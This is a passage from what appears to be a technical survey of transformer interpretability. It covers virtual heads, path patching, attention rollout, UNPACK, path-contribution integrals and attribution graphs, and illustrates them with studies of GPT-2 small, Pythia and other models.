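In an attention-only model with frozen patterns, each g is a linear map H, and the joint part of two layers reduces to H_j H_i h, the sum of all virtual heads between them. For k layers, the joint part is the sum of all paths that pass through one head in each layer. Kim and Lim's quantity therefore extends a term of order k to complete models. There it also includes the effects of MLPs and of changes in attention patterns and normalization, so it doesn't measure virtual heads alone.

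The analysis covered groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It put the joint part on a common scale by dividing its length by the length of the output of the group's last layer. In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose during training from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six layers and from 0.30 to 0.54 for groups of two. It rose in all seven models for every group size.

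They then subtracted the joint part from the stream just after the last layer of the group and let the model continue. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table gives the factor by which each deletion multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the loss, in two of the models:

| Layers in the group | Pythia-6.9B, joint part | Pythia-6.9B, random | Amber-7B, joint part | Amber-7B, random |
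|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 809 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 63.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,472 | 162 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 1,253 | 898 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

A factor of 809 adds about 6.7 nats to the loss, which nearly reduces the model to guessing, while a factor of 1.8 adds about 0.6 nats. The joint part did more damage than the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the margin varied widely.

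These results are good evidence that adjacent layers don't work independently, but the control is fairly weak. Later layers are probably insensitive to much of a random direction, so almost any vector the model uses might do more damage than a random one of equal length. Computing the joint part also requires running layers on streams with the preceding layers' outputs removed, which never occur in normal use. A ratio above 1 means the joint part is longer than anything the last layer actually wrote.

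Kim and Lim's findings can be reconciled with those of Csordás and colleagues. In Pythia-410M, the only model for which Kim and Lim map the pattern layer by layer, the joint computation is concentrated in a band of fairly early layers, which agrees with the strong dependence in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. Kim and Lim measured only adjacent layers, so their study doesn't show how much distant layers produce together.

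### The growing residual stream

Distance also matters because the residual stream can grow with depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the stream's length (its norm) grows by about 4.5 percent per layer through most of the network. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, but it makes up a shrinking share of the total. After 30 layers, the stream is about 3.7 times as long (1.045^30). Normalization divides by this length, so a later head reads the old output at about 27 percent of its original strength.

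Part of this growth is expected, since each layer adds to the stream. Csordás and colleagues note that layers' outputs have the same expected size before training, so each new output changes the stream less than the one before. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training methods penalize large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grows faster than the layers' outputs, and the size of those outputs relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model, especially for attention. In GPT-2 XL, the later layers do write larger outputs. One proposed explanation is that a layer can easily outweigh old information by writing something larger, but can't easily erase it because normalization hides the stream's true scale.

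If the growth continued at the same rate throughout GPT-2 XL, an output would lose half its relative strength in 16 layers. Of the model's 1,128 pairs of layers, 528 are at least that far apart. The loss would weaken every virtual head formed between the layers in these pairs, which could greatly reduce the number a researcher has to consider.

The argument favours short jumps between layers, but not necessarily short paths. The embedding enters the stream first, so its signal is weak by the time a late head reads it directly. A chain of heads in nearby layers can write the signal again at each step. Strong growth of the stream could therefore weaken many two-head paths while making some longer ones more important.

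Experiments in which each layer can read only what the last k layers wrote give some evidence that layers depend mainly on a limited range of earlier layers. With very small k, the loss of GPT-2 XL rises to nearly 9 nats, compared with 3.14 normally, and most of the improvement comes as k goes from about 10 to 25. The result is hard to interpret for larger k, because a limit of 25 layers doesn't affect the first 25 layers. GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers, shows no clear limit.

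An output that is small relative to the stream can also still have a large influence, since a later head can have large weights for its direction. In GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identifies 1,051 significant connections among 28,512 possible ones, counting queries, keys and values separately. The median connection spans five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs, and the proportion of connected pairs roughly doubles with distance. These connections are calculated from the weights, so they don't account for the stream's growth. They suggest that later heads often have weights suited to reading the outputs of distant earlier heads, even if those outputs have become small relative to the stream.

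### Term-importance analysis at full scale

No one appears to have published a term-importance analysis of a large language model, so Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that virtual heads matter more in larger models remains untested by their method. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since an 80-layer model would need only 82 runs per text.

MLPs are harder to handle. If they recompute their outputs from a stream that contains only short paths, those outputs no longer separate into paths, and the change in loss includes the effect of neurons switching on or off. If they keep their complete outputs from the normal run, even the run without any heads contains information that earlier heads moved and MLPs then processed. Freezing each neuron's ratio of output to input keeps the orders separate, and the original algorithm then works with little change. But the ratios come from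 a run with every path present, so the loss measured at low orders would still depend on paths that had been removed.

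## Removing one path at a time

Term-importance analysis measures all paths of the same order together, so it can't show which virtual heads matter. To test one virtual head, a researcher changes what a single later head reads from a single earlier head, while every other component still reads the normal residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the earlier head's output and add a different output in its place. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced this technique, called path patching, and used it to trace how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

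### How path patching works

The method compares the original text, whose prediction the researcher wants to explain, with a similar replacement that lacks the information under study. In the work on names, the replacement keeps the wording but uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats and nothing indicates the answer.

The head whose output changes is the sender, and the input it may affect, such as a later head's values, is the receiver. The test takes four runs:

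1. Run the model on the replacement text and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original text and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original again. Give the sender its output from step 1 and every other head its output from step 2, but let the MLPs and normalization recompute. Save the values that the receiver would compute from this stream.
4. Run it on the original once more, with the receiver using the values saved in step 3 and everything else working normally. Compare the prediction with the one from step 2.

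Fixing the other heads in step 3 keeps the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. In step 4 those heads are no longer fixed, so the change can spread from the receiver to the logits by any route. In a model without MLPs or normalization, step 3 just replaces the receiver's input x with x − h(original) + h(replacement), where x is the normal stream and h is the sender's output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the effect of a connection e_ij from component i to component j as

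s_ij(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with e_ij replaced))

Here f is the model and M is any measure of its output, such as the loss or the difference between two logits. If M is the loss, a useful connection has a negative score, because cutting it raises the loss. A researcher can also replace the sender's output with zero or an average, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

### A connection is more than a path

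Cutting a connection removes every path that runs through it. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head in the fourth layer can send output to the values of a head in the eighth. Counting only attention paths, there are 13³ = 2,197 ways to get from the embedding to the sender and 13⁴ = 28,561 ways to get from the receiver to the logits. About 63 million paths therefore use the connection, and only one of them is the virtual head made of just these two heads.

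Adding a third head with a weight of 1 to the toy model with OV weights of 0.5 and 2 shows the difference. The stream then grows from 1 to 1.5, 4.5 and finally 9. If the second head no longer reads the first head's output, it writes 2 instead of 3, the third head writes 3.5 instead of 4.5, and the final value is 7. Half of the loss of 2 comes from the path through only the first two heads, and half from the path through all three. Removing only the first of these paths would give 8, but the third head would still have to read the full 4.5.

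Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to complete paths. They rewrite the model so that every path starts from its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f_1 and f_2 computes

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

which they expand into

x_a + f_1(x_b) + f_2(x_c + f_1(x_d))

When all four copies of the input contain the same text, the expanded network is equivalent to the original. Putting the replacement text into x_d alone changes only the path through both layers. The layers can be nonlinear, but if f_2 is nonlinear, the effect of changing x_d depends on the text in x_c.

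In a two-layer attention-only model, no attention layer comes before the sender or after the receiver. Cutting the connection from a first-layer head to a second-layer head's values therefore removes exactly one virtual head and leaves the second-layer head's attention pattern unchanged.

Most searches in larger models still work with connections rather than whole paths. ACDC, an automated method from 2023 described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, starts at the output and patches the connections leading into each component. It deletes a connection if the size of its effect is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those leading into the component that the connection comes from. The remaining connections don't show which of the many paths through them carry the effect.

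### Induction heads measured token by token

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports an early test of this kind. Its narrowest account of the two induction heads recovered only 35 percent of their benefit, but after several refinements the account recovered 86 percent and was still fairly specific.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran similar tests with path patching on what appears, from its description, to be the same model. They used all tokens instead of ones chosen to favour induction. They also took the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging, so that improvements on some tokens could not offset damage on others. The restrictions in the two studies match closely, though not exactly:

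| What the induction heads receive from the true text | Recovered, average loss | Recovered, absolute change per token |
|---|---|---|
| Values: embedding only | 90% | 64% |
| Values: also what first-layer heads make of the same token | 97% | 86% |
| Queries: embedding only | 51% | 49% |
| Queries: also what first-layer heads make of the same token | 76% | 73% |
| Keys: previous-token head only | 79% | 53% |
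| All three in their narrowest form | 35% | 28% |

The virtual heads look much more important in the last column. Restricting the values to the embedding disrupts these heads and leaves 36 percent of the effect unexplained instead of 10 percent. When both induction heads read an unrelated text, the loss on a token changes by 0.70 nats on average, up or down, so 36 percent is about 0.25 nats. Most of this again involves first-layer heads that change the form of a token's information without moving it. Virtual heads that move information twice account for about 14 percent, compared with 3 percent on the other measure.

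The two columns can differ this much because increases and decreases in loss cancel out in the average. If removing a path raises the loss by 0.3 on one token and lowers it by 0.25 on another, the average change is 0.025 but the average absolute change is 0.275. Virtual heads may therefore change many individual predictions while barely improving the average loss, which is what term-importance analysis measures. The studies also chose different tokens, which contributes to the gap, and neither study separates the two causes.

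Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also examined where their account failed. In an article that mentions the "Newport Folk" Festival and then the "Newport Jazz" Festival, the intact model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model is worse at induction and so has a lower loss on "Jazz". Elsewhere, the patched model did badly on words that had appeared before in a different context. They therefore proposed that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur. Adding the paths this requires raised the share explained by the full account from 55 to 73.5 percent.

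### V-composition in the naming circuit

The clearest known V-composition in a language model trained on ordinary text is in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. On their sentences, the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. They worked backwards from the logits, using path patching at each stage to find which heads fed into the ones they had already identified.

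At the end of the chain, four inhibition heads act on the mover heads' queries, which keeps the mover heads from copying "John". At the final position, the inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

To find out what the inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was repeated, some changed whether its first occurrence came before or after the other name, and some changed both. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the correct and the repeated name:

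| Name that the signal refers to | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position is enough to make the model give the wrong name a higher logit, but changing the name is not. The position signal contributes roughly ±2.3 to the logit difference, and the name signal contributes roughly ±1.

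The inhibition heads thus transmit the position of the first "John", although they attend to the second one. Some earlier head must have brought this information to the second "John", where the inhibition heads read it through their values. The two steps form a virtual head whose attention pattern leads from the end of the sentence through the second "John" to the first.

Path patching into the inhibition heads' values identified four heads whose replacement clearly lowered the logit difference. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word just after the first. Patching the queries had no significant effect, but some heads mattered through the keys, where the duplicate-token heads seem to have the opposite effect. Zeroing a whole duplicate-token head would have mixed its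 opposing effects.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether these four heads are the source of the position signal by replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position differed. This produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference caused by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8 percent of that drop. This is strong evidence about what information the heads supply but weaker evidence about the route, because replacing a head's complete output affects everything that reads it, and only the path patching isolates the values.

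Even path patching does not isolate a virtual head completely. The MLPs between sender and receiver recompute during the test, so part of the signal may pass through them. Analyzing the weights helps because it can leave the MLPs out. Merullo and colleagues found the two-dimensional channel between the duplicate-token head in the fourth layer and the inhibition heads by multiplying the heads' matrices directly, with no MLP in between. Chen, Plaat and van Stein also recovered the connections from both kinds of sender without replacing any activations in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026).

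It took longer to work out what the position signal encodes. Lengthening the text before the names left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the signal does not depend on absolute position. They suspected that it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, later traced it instead to the name's position relative to another word in the sentence. Merullo and colleagues found that, whichever names the sentence contained, they could make a mover head avoid either the first or the second by scaling one direction in an inhibition head's output. Induction heads usually copy the next token, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they produce a position signal.

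Term-importance analysis would measure almost no effect from removing this virtual head. The virtual head helps the model because the mover heads use its output in their queries, which shifts their attention to "Mary". The analysis freezes attention patterns, so the mover heads would still attend to "Mary" after the virtual head was removed. This can't have affected the 2021 result, because a two-layer model has no later heads to read a virtual head's output. In a deeper model, the method would miss any virtual head that works by changing later attention patterns.

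### A model that depends on its virtual head

Adhikari's two-layer model for naming the unrepeated person has one head per layer and no MLPs or normalization. Its logits are therefore the sum of four terms: one for the direct path, one for each head, and one for the virtual head. With six names, there are only 60 possible texts.

Adhikari cut each kind of composition separately by subtracting the first layer's output from what the second head reads:

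| Connection cut | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Into the queries (Q-composition) | about 100% |
| Into the values (V-composition) | about 93.33% |
| Into the keys (K-composition) | about 26.67% |

Adhikari's abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but these figures point to queries and values. If the intact model was right on all 60 texts, cutting the values caused 56 errors and cutting the keys caused 16.

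Cutting the path into the values removes only the virtual head's term, because the second head's attention pattern doesn't change. Without that term, the trained model fails almost completely. It does worse than picking one of the two names at random, which would be right half the time. The other three terms must therefore favour a wrong answer on most texts, and the virtual head normally outweighs them.

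The result is a counterexample to any general claim that V-composition is unimportant in two-layer models, but a narrow one, because the model has an eight-dimensional residual stream and learned a single task. The task doesn't require composition, since a one-layer model with two heads solves it perfectly. Adhikari suggests that composition may be easier to learn than dividing the work between two independent heads, but does not test this directly.

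### Removing a single virtual weight

A virtual head has its own effective weight for every pair of vocabulary tokens, and most of these weights may have nothing to do with its function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note by Turner, Wu and Batson, measures the effect of removing such weights one at a time. Their one-layer model has four heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers replace its MLP with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP's output, and add back the transcoder's error.

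The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Multiplying out the matrices between inputs, features and logits gives six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Input to logit through a head | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through a head | 83.9 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to input, in attention scores | 104.9 |

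The 331 million connections share the same 256 dimensions, so the model can produce them all from 2.9 million parameters. Training therefore can't set each connection independently, and some are large only as side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, they derive the change on a single prediction exactly:

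Δloss = ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (the last term only if j is the correct token)

Here p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and s is how active the weight's source is. For a weight that runs through a head, s is the head's total attention to the source token.

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 nats if the token is wrong and raises it by 0.935 nats if the token is right. The weight therefore helps on average if the token is right in more than 6.5 percent of such cases.

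Effectiveness, the estimated effect on the output probabilities, is for the same kind of weight

½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

In the example, this gives 0.045 nats. If the token's probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, a weight of the same size would have about 1/900 of the effect.

This explains why the harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" matters so little despite its size. Other paths keep the probability of "utions" low, so the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

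Large weights can be misleading, but for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones are very helpful. They lead to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters.

Computing helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation even in this small model, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 48 percent were helpful on average, 13 percent had no effect and the rest were harmful, but the combined effect of the harmful weights was only about 8 percent of that of the helpful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mixture.

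Deleting the least effective 45 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats. But even without the least effective 85 percent, about 50 million weights remain, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that finding better units of description is a more promising way to simplify the model than finding better rules for deleting weights.

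Much of this also applies to virtual heads. In a two-layer attention-only model with frozen attention patterns and no normalization, each entry of W_U W_OV2 W_OV1 W_E also adds to a single logit, so the formula for helpfulness holds exactly if s is the total weight that the combined pattern A2A1 puts on the source token. With a vocabulary of 4,096, one virtual head would have about 16.8 million such entries, all determined by a matrix of rank 64 at most. Interference is therefore likely, and a large entry would be poor evidence that a virtual head connects two tokens for a reason.

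As with a virtual head, no edit to the original parameters removes just one virtual weight, because each parameter contributes to many of them.

The virtual heads may have had little total effect in 2021 because their helpful and harmful contributions cancelled. The small share of harm in the sample makes this explanation less likely, since it means that weights in the one-layer model cancel only slightly. But nobody has checked whether the same is true of paths through two heads, and this can't be tested in a one-layer model. A one-layer model also has no later heads whose attention could change when a weight is removed, and the virtual heads in GPT-2 small's naming circuit work by changing the attention of later heads.

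## Scoring paths without removing them

Removing paths one at a time requires running the model again for every path or connection. Recording one normal run and calculating from it how much each path contributed takes less compute. The simplest method of this kind, attention rollout, uses only the attention patterns.

### Multiplying attention patterns across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to know how much each input token contributes to a vector in a late layer. The late layers' own attention weights are a poor guide, because by then every position holds a mixture of many tokens. Rollout averages the patterns of all the heads in layer l into one matrix Ā_l, mixes it equally with the identity to represent the residual stream, and multiplies across layers:

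R = ½(Id + Ā_L) · … · ½(Id + Ā_2) · ½(Id + Ā_1)

For two layers this multiplies out to

R = ¼ Id + ¼ Ā_1 + ¼ Ā_2 + ¼ Ā_2Ā_1

With twelve heads per layer, Ā_2Ā_1 is the average of the 144 virtual heads' patterns A2A1. Rollout is therefore a path expansion with fixed weights in place of the OV matrices. In a two-layer model, the virtual heads always get a quarter of the total. In a 12-layer model, paths through n heads get a share of C(12,n)/2^12, so paths through four to eight heads get 85 percent, and the direct path and all the single heads together get 0.3 percent. These shares come from the formula, so they are the same for every text and would be the same for an untrained model.

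Because rollout leaves out the OV matrices, it can mislead in two ways. It counts a virtual head in full even if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it counts a head that cancels earlier output as bringing in more information.

Rollout still did much better than raw attention in the original test. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared both methods with gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

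Unlike language models, that six-layer model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the mask biases rollout towards early tokens. For example, if two heads each spread their attention evenly over all permitted positions in a three-token text, their virtual head's attention from the last position is 0.61 on the first token and 0.11 on the last.

Depth can also make the rows of R more alike, so that R ranks source tokens in nearly the same order for every destination. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found this in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. They measured how much the rows differ by taking half the largest total difference between any two rows. They also state that rollout is not a faithful attribution of the whole model, because it omits the value and output matrices, normalization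 and MLPs.

### Sending credit backward from one logit

UNPACK, the method introduced in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keeps the matrices that rollout drops. Chen and colleagues treat both heads and MLPs as lookups that select stored vectors and sum them. A head selects positions by its attention weights, and an MLP selects output vectors by how active its neurons are. UNPACK fixes all these selections at their values from one normal run, then traces a single logit back to the input tokens.

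It starts with the credit of each component, meaning how much the component's output raises the target logit relative to the average logit. A head that receives credit I at position q first divides it among the positions it attended to:

I_s = I · A_qs (u_s · d) / Σ_r A_qr (u_r · d)

Here u_s = W_OV x_s is what the head would move from position s, and d is the direction of interest. For a head that writes directly to the logits, d is the direction of the target token. For heads further back, d is the attention layer's actual output.

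One third of each position's share then goes to the earlier components that produced the key, one third to those that produced the query, and one third to those that produced the value. Within each branch, a component's portion depends on how much it contributed to the attention score or the value vector. An MLP has only one branch, which leads to the earlier components that activated its neurons. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

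When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, as rollout does, the first token received the most credit on 32 percent of sentences from the naming task. This never happened with the full formula, which includes u_s, because heads that attend to the first token usually move very little from it.

Credit can be negative, so shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by the sum would give shares of 10 and −9. UNPACK instead divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 1.52. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59, which add up to only 0.07 instead of 1, so most of the credit is lost. Without any such limit, the method ranked input tokens at about chance level.

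The equal split is a convention, so UNPACK can't show whether a model relies more on V-composition than on Q- or K-composition. Credit that reaches a token through the values of two heads is multiplied by 1/9 whatever the heads do. UNPACK can only rank components within a branch.

Even within the value branch, the rule may credit the wrong component. Suppose two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to a value vector (3, 4). They receive 9/25 and 16/25 of the credit, even if the target logit depends only on the first coordinate, because the rule is based on the value vector and not on how it is later used.

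### How well the credit matches known effects

Chen and colleagues compared their scores with ablation in five Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each component one score for its influence on all later attention heads and another for its influence on all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to every later attention layer, or to every later MLP, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

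These correlations are high, but they are weak evidence about virtual heads. The attention score measures only how much a component makes the later heads' key matches vary across positions, and it comes from an earlier step than the backward tracing. The comparison also used only about five components per layer, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. Components spread out like this are easier to rank correctly than components with similar scores.

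The naming circuit in GPT-2 small is a more relevant test, since path patching had already shown that duplicate-token heads and induction heads feed the values of the inhibition heads. Chen and colleagues traced back from the inhibition heads on 100 sentences and ranked the earlier heads in the value branch, excluding the first layer. A duplicate-token head appeared in 95 percent of cases, at a median rank of 1, and an induction head in 96 percent, at a median rank of 2. Previous-token heads, which have no established role in this connection, appeared in 21 percent.

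UNPACK also did reasonably well on a circuit that completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier patching experiments had found that seven heads read their values from the MLPs in layers 2 to 4. The highest-ranked of these MLPs had a median rank of 2 among 17 to 23 candidates, again excluding the first layer.

Leaving out the first layer matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran the same tracing on control sentences in which no name repeats, so there is nothing for the inhibition heads to suppress. The table gives shares of the credit passed back from the inhibition heads through all three branches:

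| Heads receiving credit | Naming sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head in layer 4 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Induction head in layer 6 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Three heads in layer 2 | 10.7% | 14.0% |
| Five heads in layer 1 | 53.2% | 57.6% |

The two heads with known roles lose over 90 percent of their credit when the task is absent, while the first-layer heads keep theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer components act like a bias, adding much the same thing on every text. The second-layer heads in the table behave this way too.

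Those heads can still be important, because a constant contribution can be essential, just as a neuron may need its bias to become active. Path patching misses such a contribution when a head's output is the same in the control sentence, since replacing one with the other changes nothing. UNPACK measures what went into one prediction rather than what differs between two texts, as path patching does, so a ranking from a single text can put heads with no special role in the task far above the virtual heads that perform it.

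### Integrating along every path

UNPACK needs conventions because it has to divide the output of non-linear components. Complete Path Contribution, the method behind the search for the k strongest paths, avoids them by moving the input gradually. Liu and colleagues choose a baseline input x', such as an average image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x. A number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For a path through one unit per layer, with activations A_0 to A_L, the contribution is

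C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) · … · (∂A_1/∂A_0) · (dA_0/dα) dα

At every step along the line, the product of derivatives measures how much a small change in the input affects the output through this path alone. The integral adds up these effects.

The contributions of all paths sum to the total change in the output y. This change is the integral of dy/dα, and the chain rule writes dy/dα as a sum with one product of derivatives for each path. Integrating this sum term by term gives each path's contribution. The paths through any one neuron or head therefore add up exactly to that component's contribution.

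Suppose a network computes a + b − c, where c = ab, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The direct paths from a and b contribute 1 each. On the path from a through c, the derivative is −b, which equals −α when the inputs have moved a fraction α of the way. Its average is −½, so the path contributes −½. The path from b through c also contributes −½, and the four contributions add up to the output of 1. Removing either path through c alone would change the output by 1, rather than ½. In this network, each path's contribution equals its Shapley value, an average of its effect over every combination of the other paths.

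In an attention-only model with frozen patterns and no normalization, all the derivatives are constant, so with a baseline of zero, a virtual head's contribution to a logit is its term in the path expansion. If the patterns can change, the derivative of a head's output also includes effects through its queries and keys, so the contribution of a pair of heads mixes query, key and value composition. Another difficulty with text is that the points on the line between two token embeddings generally aren't tokens, and the model never receives such inputs in normal use.

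### Why the search is difficult

Because of the integral, a path's contribution is a sum of products of derivatives, with one product for each step between baseline and input. If it were a single product, taking logarithms would turn it into a sum, and fast algorithms for finding the longest route through a network could find the strongest path. That method doesn't work for a sum of products, because a path that is strong at one step may be weak at another or have the opposite sign.

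Liu and colleagues therefore work backward from the output once for every step and record the largest effect that any continuation from each unit could have. They multiply these figures by the strength of a partial path at each step and add up the sizes to get the upper bound that guides the search. In the 12-layer network of 128 neurons per layer, the search found the strongest 100,000 paths in 11 minutes, with memory use reaching 80 gigabytes on a laptop that had 36.

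The method hasn't been applied to language models at this level of detail. Liu and colleagues estimate that storing the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Searching over whole heads would shrink the problem, but a head contains many numbers that interact differently with the next layer, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The number of paths that matter may also be large. In an image classifier with three hidden layers and over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1 percent of the paths, which could still be a million, accounted for half of the output.

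### Pairs of heads in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues calculated the contributions of all pairs of attention heads between two chosen layers, without searching. They used ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by treating patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens. In each of the two layers, a path either goes through one of the twelve heads or bypasses them all, which gives four groups of paths. They measured each group's contribution to the correct class on 50 images per class.

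Paths that went through a head in both layers of a pair contributed little overall. For layers 1 and 5, the largest contribution came from paths that bypassed the heads of layer 1 and went through a head of layer 5. For layers 5 and 10, it came from paths that went through a head of layer 5 and bypassed those of layer 10. For layers 1 and 10, nearly all of the contribution came from paths that bypassed the heads of both layers.

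The total for pairs of heads was small because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled out, at least for layers 1 and 5 and for layers 5 and 10. The pattern of contributions also varied between images of the same class, and parts of it changed sign. This fits the idea that virtual heads can be active without improving the average result much. But the groups aren't strictly virtual heads, because a path through a head in layer 1 and another in layer 5 may also pass through heads and MLPs in between. The study also covers only one image model and four classes.

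### Influence between features

Attribution graphs describe how a language model produced a single prediction. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, and the active transcoder features become the nodes of the graph. Each edge gives the effect of one feature on a later one. Researchers freeze the attention patterns to make these effects linear.

An edge between features at different positions sums the effects of every head, and every chain of heads, that could have carried the information. The graph therefore includes virtual heads but doesn't show them separately. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an edge that spans ten attention layers combines 13^10 routes, about 138 billion.

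*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example of what an attribution graph can leave unexplained. Claude Haiku 3.5 continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't identify the heads that carried the name or explain why they attended to it.

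Their method for the second problem, QK attribution, uses sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few interpretable features. If the stream at the query position is Σ a_i f_i and the stream at the key position is Σ b_j g_j, where f and g are feature directions and a and b their strengths, the attention score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j)

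together with terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Each term belongs to one pair of features. This is the same multiplication that separates Q- and K-composition, except that it sorts the stream by what the information represents and not by which head wrote it.

For "Aunt Sally", the terms showed that the heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads (roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads) stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it gave typical aunt names instead.

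The method can also show that the choice of head carries information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges start from features at the word "banana", but one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries these edges when the color fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" feature on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

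QK attribution explains attention scores, not the final attention weights. A position with a high score may still get little attention because another position scores higher, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases.

### Breaking chains of heads into single steps

To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues had to deal with the billions of routes. They did so by placing features at every layer of the residual stream and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads of the same layer can still carry an edge side by side, but chains of heads in different layers no longer can. The part of the edge from feature s to feature t that goes through head h is

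a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ts

where v_s and v_t are the directions of the features, a_s and a_t are their strengths, and A^h_ts is the attention from the position of t to the position of s. They call this the head's loading on the edge.

A virtual head now appears as two separate edges that meet at intermediate features. This is easier to interpret if those features are meaningful, because the graph shows what the first head wrote and what the second one read. But if the first head's output activates twenty features, the single term for the virtual head becomes twenty routes. The autoencoders also fail to reproduce part of the residual stream, and on one multiple-choice question this error hid where the "correct answer" features came from. The edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the text being analyzed.

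Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might instead pick out the important chains of heads in the original graphs. The search by Liu and colleagues is one candidate, if someone can make it work for whole heads.

### One head with several jobs

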